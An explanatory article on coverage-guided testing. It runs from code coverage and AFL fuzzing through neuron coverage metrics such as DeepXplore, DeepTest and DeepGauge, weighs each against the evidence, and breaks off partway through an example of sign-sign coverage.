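# Coverage-guided testing of neural networks and language-model agents

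## Code coverage and coverage-guided fuzzing before neural networks

Coverage-guided testing measures how much of a software system the tests have exercised (their coverage) and uses that measurement to choose further tests. For ordinary programs, coverage counts parts of the code, such as lines or branches. Developers use it to find code that no test has run, and automatic testing tools called fuzzers use it to decide which of their generated inputs to keep. In 2017, researchers began applying the method to neural networks, counting artificial neurons instead of lines of code. They later extended it to language models and to agents, which are language models that act over several steps by calling tools. The method's main successes, and many of the objections to it, predate this research and come from work on ordinary code.

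### Test suites and coverage criteria

A test case runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the result is right, most often an expected answer that a programmer has written down. Test adequacy is whether a suite is good enough for its purpose, usually finding the faults that matter. Nobody can measure adequacy directly because the number of faults still hidden in a program is unknowable, as Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Developers and researchers therefore use a proxy, usually a coverage criterion, which is a rule that lists things a suite should exercise so that a tool can report the share exercised.

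Three common criteria differ in how closely they look at a decision in the code. Take a program of five lines that sets the price of a ticket:

```
def price(age, member):
    p = 10
    if age < 12 or member:
        p = 5
    return p
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the suite runs. A single test, with a child of eight who is not a member, runs all five lines and scores 100%. Branch coverage, also known as decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that the suite produces. The first test makes the decision on line three true, so the suite needs a second test that makes it false, such as an adult of thirty who is not a member. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the suite to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay fixed. The first two tests show this for age. To show it for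 membership, the suite needs a third test, with a member of thirty, to compare with the non-member of thirty. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, note that the aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical software in an aircraft.

Suppose members should get in free, but the programmer misread the rule. Both tests in the branch-covering suite pass, while the third test, added to satisfy MC/DC, correctly fails. Now suppose the rule also gives twelve-year-olds the child's price, so line three should read `age <= 12`. The tests miss this mistake despite full coverage on all three criteria, because none of them includes a twelve-year-old.

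One criterion subsumes another when every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. MC/DC subsumes branch coverage, and branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. Path coverage, which counts whole routes through the program, subsumes both branch and statement coverage. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, rank statement coverage as the simplest and weakest criterion and path coverage as one of the most powerful and most resource-intensive. A suite that satisfies a stronger criterion can still miss a mistake that a suite satisfying only a weaker one finds. In the ticket program, a single test with the thirty-year-old member runs every line and exposes the free-entry mistake, while the two tests that cover every branch miss it.

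All these criteria have the same arithmetic underneath. Let *G* be the finite set of goals (the lines, say) and *g*(*t*) the goals that test *t* meets. The coverage of a suite *T* is then

coverage(*T*) = |⋃ *g*(*t*) for *t* in *T*| / |*G*|.

Adding a test can only enlarge the union, so coverage never falls (monotonicity). The order of the tests does not change the union, so it does not affect coverage (order independence). Because *G* is finite, coverage has a known maximum, and testers can stop when they reach it, at least when every goal is reachable.

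In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that a measure needs these properties to count as a coverage criterion. As an example of a plausible measure that lacks them, they describe a tool that scores a test suite by the variance of some internal value. Two tests that produce +10 and −10 score 100. Adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the first two. Ignoring any test that lowers the score would prevent this drop, but the score would then depend on the order of the tests. If the ±10 tests come first, the tool discards the others and reports 100. If the ±5 tests come first, it keeps all four and reports 62.5.

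### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. A blind fuzzer ignores what earlier inputs did when it generates new ones. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made coverage-guided fuzzing standard, and its successor AFL++ has the same basic design. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes a loop that runs roughly as follows.

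1. The user supplies a few example inputs, and the fuzzer places them in a queue. These are the first seeds; all the stored seeds together are the corpus.
2. The fuzzer takes a seed from the queue and trims it to the smallest file that still produces the same behaviour.
3. It mutates the seed many times over. It flips bits, adds or subtracts small integers, inserts values that often cause trouble (zero, the largest integer), deletes or duplicates blocks, and splices two seeds together.
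4. It runs the program on each mutated file. Extra instructions, which the compiler has inserted at the branch points, record which edges the run took. An edge is a jump from one block of code to another.
5. If the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the file to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the file away.
6. It returns to step 2.

Edges carry more information than blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but only the second takes the edges BD, DC and CE. AFL also keeps a rough count of how often a run takes each edge, in ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A move from one range to another counts as new behavior, but a change within a range, such as a loop running 48 times instead of 47, does not.

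AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which its maintainers now mark as outdated, reports a test of how much each part of this feedback contributes. The target was GNU patch, a program that applies the edits listed in a diff file. The only seed was a dummy text file, which reached 163 edges.

| What the fuzzer kept | Edges reached | Best input it built |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind, long run) | 265 | First four bytes of a diff |
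| Inputs that reached a new block | 1,130 | An almost valid diff |
| Inputs that took a new edge | 2,070 | A diff with one chunk of edits |
| New edges or new hit-count ranges (AFL) | 2,597 | A diff with four chunks |

The fuzzer had no description of the diff format. It built a diff piece by piece, because each fragment that got further into the parser reached new code and stayed in the queue. However, the test used only one program, and the tool's own developer ran it. In a companion run that started from a valid diff, the full AFL model found one crash and the other strategies found none. One crash is too few to show whether the strategies differ in finding bugs, as opposed to covering edges.

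The loop relies on two things that ordinary programs provide. The first is a built-in way to detect failures, called an oracle. AFL++ saves any input that makes the program hang or die with a fatal signal, such as the one for an illegal memory access. No one has to write down the right answer for millions of generated files, because a crash is wrong whatever the right answer was. However, the fuzzer misses any mistake that causes neither a crash nor a hang, so it could run the ticket program for a year without finding either pricing mistake.

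The other is that a new branch usually means new logic, because a programmer wrote it to handle some case. As Yan and colleagues put it, covering a new statement suggests that the test has exercised new functionality, a discrete and modular event. Branches also divide a hard problem into easy steps. If a parser checks the first byte of a file and then the second, a file with the right first byte takes a new edge, and the fuzzer can then work on the second byte. If the program checks all the bytes at once, coverage doesn't show partial progress. *Data Coverage for Guided Fuzzing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LCMS, a colour management library that compares four bytes of its input with a fixed number in a single test. Three right bytes produce the same coverage as none, so the fuzzer has to guess all four together. It needs about three billion tries for an even chance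 of success, which takes more than a month at a thousand runs a second.

Even so, the practical record is strong. Wang and colleagues credit coverage-guided fuzzing with more than 40,000 bugs in 650 popular projects.

### How well code coverage predicts fault detection

That record shows that coverage is a good guide for generating inputs. Inozemtseva and Holmes designed an experiment to test a separate question, whether high coverage indicates a good test suite. They were concerned that suite size could confound the results, because a bigger suite covers more code and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage itself contributed nothing.

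They took five open-source Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines, along with the developers' tests. They drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes from these tests, ranging from 3 tests to 3,000 where the program had that many. The faults were mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a negated condition. A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on that mutant. They compared each suite's share of killed mutants with its statement coverage, its decision coverage and its modified condition coverage, a close relative of MC/DC.

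When suite size was ignored, coverage appeared to predict the share of all mutants killed very well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical ordering) between 0.79 and 0.95. When size was held fixed, the correlation always fell, but by very different amounts. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and coverage type, which is still useful. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell to essentially zero. Stricter coverage criteria did not help, because the three kinds of coverage ranked the suites in almost the same order (τ of 0.91 or 0.92). Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps identify under-tested code but that high coverage is a poor target for test quality.

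The study acknowledges two limitations. It treated every mutant that the developers' full test suite could not kill as equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants. Its random suites also seldom reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found the relationship to appear.

Chen and colleagues, this time including Holmes, later raised a more basic objection. Developers do not set out to write a fixed number of tests, and drawing tests at random from a pool resembles neither how people write tests nor how most test generators work. Size and coverage are also so closely tied that holding either one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection, regardless of which one drives detection. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they instead picked existing tests at random, kept a test only if it added coverage, and compared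 the result with random suites of equal size. The coverage-selected suites detected the faults more often. They also did as well as or better than suites selected by killed mutants, until there were no coverage goals left to meet. But when Chen and colleagues shrank fault-detecting suites while keeping full coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes's result and this one conflict less than they seem to. Coverage helps in choosing the next test, but high coverage is weak evidence that a test suite is good, and two suites with the same coverage can differ greatly in quality.

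Fuzzing has run into the same limit. In *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?*, Borgolte (2026) observes that modern fuzzers stop gaining code coverage after about 48 hours, and he gives a short program that shows what they can miss. A loop copies the input into a ten-byte buffer. Inputs of nine and eleven bytes take the same edges, and AFL puts both loop counts in its 8–15 range, but the eleventh byte is written outside the buffer. If that overflow doesn't crash the program, the fuzzer discards the input because it adds no new coverage.

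Several groups have therefore built fuzzers that track data as well as code coverage. Wang and colleagues' WingFuzz tracks which constant data a program reads. The motivating example was libpcap, a packet-capture library whose lexer is a short loop that looks up its next state in a large table. A few inputs cover the whole loop, but code coverage cannot distinguish the 1,780 states encoded in the table. WingFuzz found 28 previously unknown bugs in projects that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, had already fuzzed heavily. *StorFuzz* (Weiß, Holl and Borgolte, 2026) instead records what the program writes to memory. Its evaluation started from corpora that months of OSS-Fuzz campaigns had saturated, so further fuzzing no longer added coverage. It found 50 previously unknown bugs, some of them 14 years old, in seven projects, including the media player VLC and the language PHP.

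A count of new bugs does not by itself prove that code coverage was the obstacle, since a new tool may find bugs in an old target for other reasons. Borgolte mentions stronger evidence from StorFuzz, which found a vulnerability in code that OSS-Fuzz had covered without ever reaching the state that triggers it. Payer (2026) describes a similar situation in the Linux kernel, where coverage has plateaued after years of fuzzing by Google, and his group looked for bugs in the areas already covered.

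Despite this, fuzzing research still uses coverage, partly because the alternatives have problems too. Borgolte quotes a warning from Böhme and colleagues that the fuzzer with the best coverage may not be the best at finding bugs. He also cites a finding by Madadi and colleagues, on Google's FuzzBench platform, that a ranking of fuzzers by bugs found agrees more strongly with a ranking by coverage than with a second, independent ranking by bugs found.

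### Neurons, activations and adversarial examples

A neural network has no hand-written branches, and the code that evaluates it runs in much the same way for every input, while the numbers it computes vary. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum *z* through a fixed function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *z*), so a negative sum becomes zero and contributes nothing to the neurons that follow. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives a probability for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest probability.

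In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases to fit the training data, a large set of inputs with known labels. It tries to minimize the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from those labels. The finished network's logic therefore lies in weights that no programmer wrote.

A network that mistakes a cat for a truck returns the wrong label without crashing, so a fuzzer cannot rely on crashes as its oracle. Adversarial examples offer a way around this. They are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. If the original has a known label and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, that label is still correct, and any other output is an error.

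The standard tools for making such inputs are gradient-based attacks, which use the gradient of the loss to determine how a small change in each pixel affects the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point close to the original image and repeatedly moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a step takes a pixel more than a fixed distance from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit.

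## DeepXplore and the first neuron coverage metric, 2017

Code coverage is nearly useless for judging a neural network's tests, because the network's code runs in much the same way for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), labelling photographs (ImageNet), steering a car from camera images, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. Ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of the Python code for all fifteen networks, and a single input was enough for most of them.

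Pei and colleagues wanted to measure how much of a network's learned logic the tests exercise. They illustrated why this matters with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mislabels a face with a red nose as a car, random test pictures tend to miss the mistake because they rarely include such a face. Random inputs to an ordinary program similarly tend to miss a branch that runs only for one particular value.

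### Counting activated neurons

Their replacement for lines of code was the neuron. An input activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

NC(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > threshold for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

Here *T* is the set of test inputs, *N* is the set of neurons, and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*.

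The formula printed in *DeepXplore* mistakenly uses ∀ ("for all") instead of ∃ ("there exists"), so read literally, it counts a neuron as covered only if every test activates it. Later in the paper, Pei and colleagues describe a covered neuron as one that exceeds the threshold for at least one input, and their figures fit only that reading. On the smallest MNIST network, ten images from the test set covered 32.7% of neurons and the full set of 10,000 covered 57.7%. Under the printed formula, adding images could not have raised coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the definition with ∃.

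In the corrected form, NC has the same arithmetic as statement or branch coverage, with neurons as the goals, so it is also monotonic and order-independent. Take a network with four neurons and three test inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Activated at 0.5 | Activated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
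| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | none |

At a threshold of 0.5 the three inputs activate neurons 1, 2 and 4, so NC is 3/4. At 0.75 they activate only neurons 1 and 2, and NC is 2/4. Input C adds nothing at either threshold. The network's answer does not enter the calculation, so C adds nothing even if it is the only input that the network gets wrong. (With "for all" in the formula, NC would be zero at both thresholds, since no neuron responds strongly to all three inputs.)

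The clown picture has the same problem. An ordinary face already activates the nose neuron and a red car already activates the red neuron, so the clown would expose the mistake without raising coverage. This happens because NC counts neurons one at a time, while the mistake depends on a combination.

One threshold for the whole network is awkward if some layers produce much larger numbers than others. Where that happens, Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs of each layer, separately for each input:

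scaled output = (output − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

The least active neuron in the layer then scores 0 and the most active scores 1, so the threshold applies to a neuron's output relative to the rest of its layer. Suppose the four neurons in the table form one layer. Neuron 4's output of 0.6 for input A becomes 0.67, because the layer's maximum for A is 0.9. Its output of 0.5 for input C becomes 0.71, because the maximum for C is 0.7. At a threshold of 0.7, C activates neuron 4 and A does not, although the neuron responded more strongly to A. *DeepGauge* (2018), which proposed several finer-grained criteria, objects that the same scaled value means different things for different inputs.

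Pei and colleagues also varied the threshold between the DeepXplore experiments. They used 0 when generating tests, 0.25 in an experiment on diversity and 0.75 when comparing NC with code coverage, so NC percentages from different experiments cannot be compared.

### Making models disagree

DeepXplore also generates tests. Its oracle is differential testing, in which a tester runs several programs built for the same task on the same input and treats any difference between their outputs as a possible fault. Developers had already used this method on C compilers and PDF viewers. The method is attractive for neural networks because it needs no labels, and labelling is expensive.

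1. It takes an unlabelled seed input to which all the models give the same label, *c*.
2. It picks one model at random to be the odd one out.
3. It picks a neuron that no test has activated so far.
4. It changes the input slightly, in the direction that most increases a combined score.
5. If the odd one out now disagrees with the others, it saves the input as a test, records which neurons the input activated, and moves to the next seed. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

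With three models, of which the third is the odd one out, the combined score for an input *x* is

score(*x*) = *F*₁(*x*)[*c*] + *F*₂(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*₃(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ · *f*(*x*)

where *F*₁(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that the first model gives to label *c*, and *f*(*x*) is the output of the dormant neuron. The first two terms keep two models at their original answer, the third pushes the remaining model away from it, and the last tries to wake the neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The search stops at the first disagreement, whether or not the chosen neuron has crossed the threshold, so coverage influences the route without being a condition for success.

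Step 4 is gradient ascent. The tool computes how the score changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The weights stay fixed, unlike in training. DeepXplore can make visible changes to the image, which projected gradient descent avoids, because it compares the models' outputs with one another instead of relying on a known label.

Visible changes still have to be realistic. For images, Pei and colleagues wrote three constraints that alter the gradient before each step. The first lets the tool only brighten or darken the whole image by the same amount. The second limits changes to a single small rectangle, as if part of the lens were blocked. The third lets the tool add small dark patches, like dirt on the camera. For Android malware, the tool may only add entries to the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, so the app keeps working. In one resulting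 test, a steering network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left on the original road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

From 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. Pei and colleagues call these erroneous behaviours, which slightly overstates what a disagreement shows. If the models give different labels to a handwritten 7, at least one is wrong, but two driving models that steer around an obstacle on different sides may both be right. Foretellix's review of the preprint, *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), made this point and warned that someone would have to sort through the disagreements by hand.

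The oracle also misses any mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues considered this unlikely for networks trained independently. The method also requires the networks to differ. When they compared a small MNIST network with a copy whose training data differed by one image out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the data differed by 10,000 images, it took 257 steps on average to find one.

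### The evidence in DeepXplore

NC can still rise after code coverage reaches 100%. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated between 26% and 33% of the neurons in the MNIST networks, and at most 1.5% in the ImageNet networks. The full MNIST test set reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the three MNIST networks, in order of size. On the PDF malware networks, however, the ordinary test set reached 100%, although the networks still misclassified almost 4% of the files. NC could then no longer be used to distinguish useful additional tests from useless ones.

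Pei and colleagues next asked whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. They took 100 pairs of MNIST images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits, and ran them through a network of 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 of these, while two images of different digits shared 46. So a suite with several digits will tend to cover more neurons than a suite with one. That is reassuring, but a tester could see which digits a suite contains by looking at the labels, and the experiment did not involve any errors.

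Only one experiment isolated the effect of coverage on the tests DeepXplore produced. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 MNIST seeds three times with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1). They measured diversity by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of two images.

| Run | Diversity, off → on | NC, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
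|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Diversity rose by between 7% and 30%, while NC rose by about one percentage point. The number of disagreements fell by between 10% and 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade-off because a tool can easily inflate the count by making tiny variations on one failure.

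The coverage term may make the generated images more diverse, but DeepXplore's measure of diversity doesn't show this. DeepXplore measured the distance from each generated image to its own seed, not the distances among the generated images, so a set of images that had all changed in the same way could score very high. The experiment also used only the lighting constraint, which changes every pixel by the same amount, so a larger distance mostly means that the image became brighter or darker. The three runs without the coverage term also differed from one another by more than any of the gains from adding it.

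DeepXplore's tests also covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test images, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. The tool searches for inputs that activate new neurons, so the higher coverage is evidence that the search works, but it isn't evidence that covering those neurons is useful.

In the last experiment, Pei and colleagues tried to repair networks by retraining them with generated images. They added 100 of these images, labelled by majority vote among the models, to the 60,000 in the MNIST training set and trained three networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random images or 100 adversarial examples. But they did not test images generated without the coverage term, so the benefit could have come entirely from choosing images on which models disagree.

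### DeepTest and steering models

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied NC to single models. Two of its four researchers had also worked on DeepXplore. The team tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which estimate a steering angle from images taken by a camera in the car. All three had placed well in a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. DeepTest uses a threshold of 0.2 on scaled outputs. In a convolutional layer, each neuron applies one small filter across the whole image and produces a grid of numbers, and DeepTest compares the average of that grid with the threshold.

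The generator resembles AFL's loop more than DeepXplore's gradient ascent. It applies two random transformations, such as a rotation and a change of contrast, to a road image. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, the generator keeps it as a new seed and tries the same transformations again before others. After a set number of failures, it moves to another image. Starting from 100 images that covered 46% of the neurons in Chauffeur's convolutional part, this search reached 88% with 254 new images. Without guidance, applying seven transformations at ten settings each reached 75% with 7,000 new images. One part of Rambo started at 97%, so its coverage could barely increase.

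With only one model at a time, disagreement could not serve as the oracle. Tian and colleagues used a metamorphic relation, which is a known relation between the right answers to two related inputs. A car should steer in about the same way on the same road in fog, so the angle for the foggy image should stay close to the angle that the human driver chose in the original. An image passes if

(human angle − model's angle for the changed image)² ≤ λ · MSE

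where MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. A small λ flags harmless deviations and a large λ lets real errors through. For simple transformations such as blurring and small rotations, at one setting of a second filter, the number of reported errors fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10.

At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours across the three models, of which Tian and colleagues manually identified 130 as false alarms. Fog produced 4,448 of the errors, including 4,112 from Rambo, while rain produced 741. (One sentence in the paper swaps the fog and rain counts, but its two tables agree on these figures.) Simple transformations produced 330, and the coverage-guided search produced 820, or 13% of the total. Most of the reported errors therefore came from adding fog or rain to images without using neuron coverage.

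Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images added to its training data. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones. They had chosen the added images at random rather than by coverage, so the improvement shows only the effect of training on fog and rain.

*DeepTest* does test NC directly, but against steering rather than errors. Tian and colleagues computed the NC of each image and correlated it with the model's steering angle, which is positive to the left and negative to the right. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. They concluded that NC can approximate the diversity of inputs and outputs. Even Epoch's result is an odd basis for that conclusion, because it means that Epoch tends to activate more neurons when it steers left, and two images can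 activate the same number of neurons without sharing any.

### Claims about test adequacy

Pei and colleagues called NC "a good metric for DNN testing comprehensiveness" (DNN stands for deep neural network). They also compared existing tests of machine learning to software tests with low code coverage, and inferred that the existing tests were unlikely to find many errors. To support the metric, they cited earlier research suggesting that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, although they noted in a footnote that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular feature. Tian and colleagues went further and assumed that a network behaves similarly on all inputs with similar neuron coverage, so that a tester could sample one input from each group.

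Neither team tested whether NC measures the adequacy of a test suite. They would have needed to compare suites of equal size with high and low NC to see which found more faults, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done for code coverage three years earlier. The experiments in the two papers support the narrower claims that NC varies where code coverage does not, that it differs between kinds of input, and that a search can raise it.

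The DeepXplore team was more cautious in private. Foretellix's review had objected that a driving network never trained to drive on the left could reach full coverage and still be badly faulty. The researchers agreed completely in a reply that Foretellix printed, and wrote that full neuron coverage guarantees nothing about all possible bugs. They were considering extending the metric to paths of neurons, modelled on path coverage.

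The stronger interpretation still spread. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) described the intuition behind coverage-guided testing, which is that a network is less likely to contain undetected bugs if its tests have high coverage, because high coverage suggests that they have exercised more of its behaviour. Researchers began testing this inference experimentally in 2019, and much of what they found went against it.

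## Finer-grained neuron coverage criteria, 2018 to 2022

Neuron coverage (NC) sets only one goal per neuron, and a few tests can meet most of those goals. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran standard test sets through several image classifiers. At a threshold of 0, NC was 100% for both the small digit reader LeNet-1 and the much larger ResNet20. On LeNet-5, another digit reader, NC reached its highest value after a tenth of the test images.

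Lei Ma's team had found a related problem in the 2018 paper *DeepGauge*. They compared ordinary test sets with the same sets plus adversarial examples. Neuron coverage (NC) was almost identical at all four thresholds they tried, although the added images made the networks fail. They attributed this partly to using a single threshold for every neuron, since typical outputs differ between individual neurons as well as between layers.

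### Counting more states of each neuron

The team proposed five criteria, three of which use a range for each neuron, measured on the training data. The tester runs the training set through the network once and records the smallest and largest output of every neuron *n*, low(*n*) and high(*n*). Outputs inside this range represent the neuron's main function, and outputs outside it are corner cases.

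*k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections. A test covers the section that the neuron's output falls into:

KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (sections that *T* covers, added up over all neurons) / (*k* · |*N*|)

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts the corner cases, of which each neuron has two:

NBC(*T*) = (|*U*| + |*L*|) / (2 · |*N*|)

Here *U* is the set of neurons whose output exceeds high(*n*) for at least one test in *T*, and *L* is the set whose output falls below low(*n*) for at least one test. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper corners:

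SNAC(*T*) = |*U*| / |*N*|

The remaining two criteria need no training data, because they rank the neurons within each layer. Top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that at least one test places among the *k* most active in their layer:

TKNC(*T*, *k*) = |{*n* in *N* : *n* is in the top *k* of its layer for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

For each test, the tester lists the *k* most active neurons in every layer. Top-*k* neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of different lists the suite produces, rather than a percentage.

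Take the four neurons and three inputs from the NC example, treat the neurons as one layer, and set every training range to 0 to 1. With four sections per neuron, the outputs fall as follows:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | New sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 (4th) | 0.1 (1st) | 0 (1st) | 0.6 (3rd) | 4 |
| B | 0.2 (1st) | 0.8 (4th) | 0 (1st) | 0.4 (2nd) | 3 |
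| C | 0.7 (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) | 0 (1st) | 0.5 (3rd) | 2 |

With four sections per neuron, KMNC is 9/16. Input C, which added nothing to NC, raises it from 7/16. With only two sections per neuron, KMNC is 7/8 and C again adds nothing. NBC and SNAC are zero because no neuron's output leaves its range. TKNC with *k* = 1 is 2/4, since neuron 1 is the most active for A and C, and neuron 2 for B. With *k* = 2, TKNC is 3/4 because neuron 4 is also among the two most active for at least one input.

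So whether C counts as a useful test depends on how finely the tester divides the range, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine that choice. The effect is just as large on real networks. The same 10,000 MNIST test images gave LeNet-5 a KMNC of 68.5% with 1,000 sections and 37.2% with 10,000. A fine division also limits the coverage a test set can reach. Each test falls into at most one section per neuron, so KMNC cannot exceed the number of tests divided by *k*. *DeepGauge* used 5,000 ImageNet images, so its KMNC with 10,000 sections could not have exceeded 50%, and on VGG-19 it was 13.5%.

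KMNC with few sections saturates much as NC does, but with many sections, almost any new image raises it. TKNP has the same sensitivity to new images, even with *k* = 1. The 5,000 ImageNet images produced 4,999 different patterns on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which makes the criterion little more than a count of images.

NBC and SNAC tend to stay low instead, because test images that resemble the training data seldom push a neuron outside its training range. On the ordinary test set, NBC was 8.6% for LeNet-5 and 2.8% for VGG-19. Some of the corners NBC counts may also be unreachable. A ReLU neuron cannot output less than zero, so if its lowest training output was zero, no test can reach its lower corner. In Usman and colleagues' run on LeNet-5, SNAC was 1.16% and NBC was half that, 0.58%, which by the definitions means that the test images reached no lower corners.

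NBC values also vary widely between studies. For LeNet-1 and the standard MNIST images, *DeepGauge* reported 43.3% and Usman and colleagues reported 0.87%. The likely cause is a difference in the trained weights or the measuring tools, and either would make a fixed NBC target hard to justify.

### Adding adversarial examples

The main evidence for the five criteria was that adversarial examples increase the coverage they measure. *DeepGauge* ran up to four attacks on each of five networks and combined each set of adversarial images with the original test set. The table gives the LeNet-4 results for JSMA, which alters relatively few pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to keep its changes as small as possible.

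| Criterion | Original tests | With JSMA | With Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC (*k* = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| TKNC (*k* = 1) | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| TKNP (*k* = 1) | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

The team inferred that higher coverage on these criteria may mean a better chance of finding defects, though they said it does not guarantee finding new ones. The experiment gives only weak support even to this cautious claim, because the original suite had 10,000 images, each enlarged suite had 20,000, and coverage on these criteria cannot fall when a suite grows. The team did not test how much of the rise in coverage came from size alone by adding 10,000 more ordinary images.

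The SNAC row raises a different doubt, because the 10,000 Carlini–Wagner images added nothing to SNAC on LeNet-4 or LeNet-5, even though the attack is designed to make networks fail. SNAC seems to depend on how strongly an attack disturbs the neurons, and a small disturbance can be enough to cause an error. The team gave much the same explanation.

### Relations between neurons

Except for TKNP, all these criteria count neurons one at a time, as NC does. To address this, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC, an aviation software criterion that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision by itself. The paper treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The change is in the neuron's sign, which is negative if the sum entering its ReLU is below zero and positive otherwise.

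Sign-sign coverage lists every pair of neurons (*a*, *b*) in which *b* is in the layer after *a*. Two tests cover the pair if they meet three conditions:

1. The sign of *a* differs between the two tests.
2. Every other neuron in *a*'s layer has the same sign in both.
3. The sign of *b* differs between the two tests.

Coverage is the share of neuron pairs that some two tests in the suite cover. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two numbers as input. The table gives the sums before ReLU for three neurons in one layer and one in the next:

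| Input | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | *b*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

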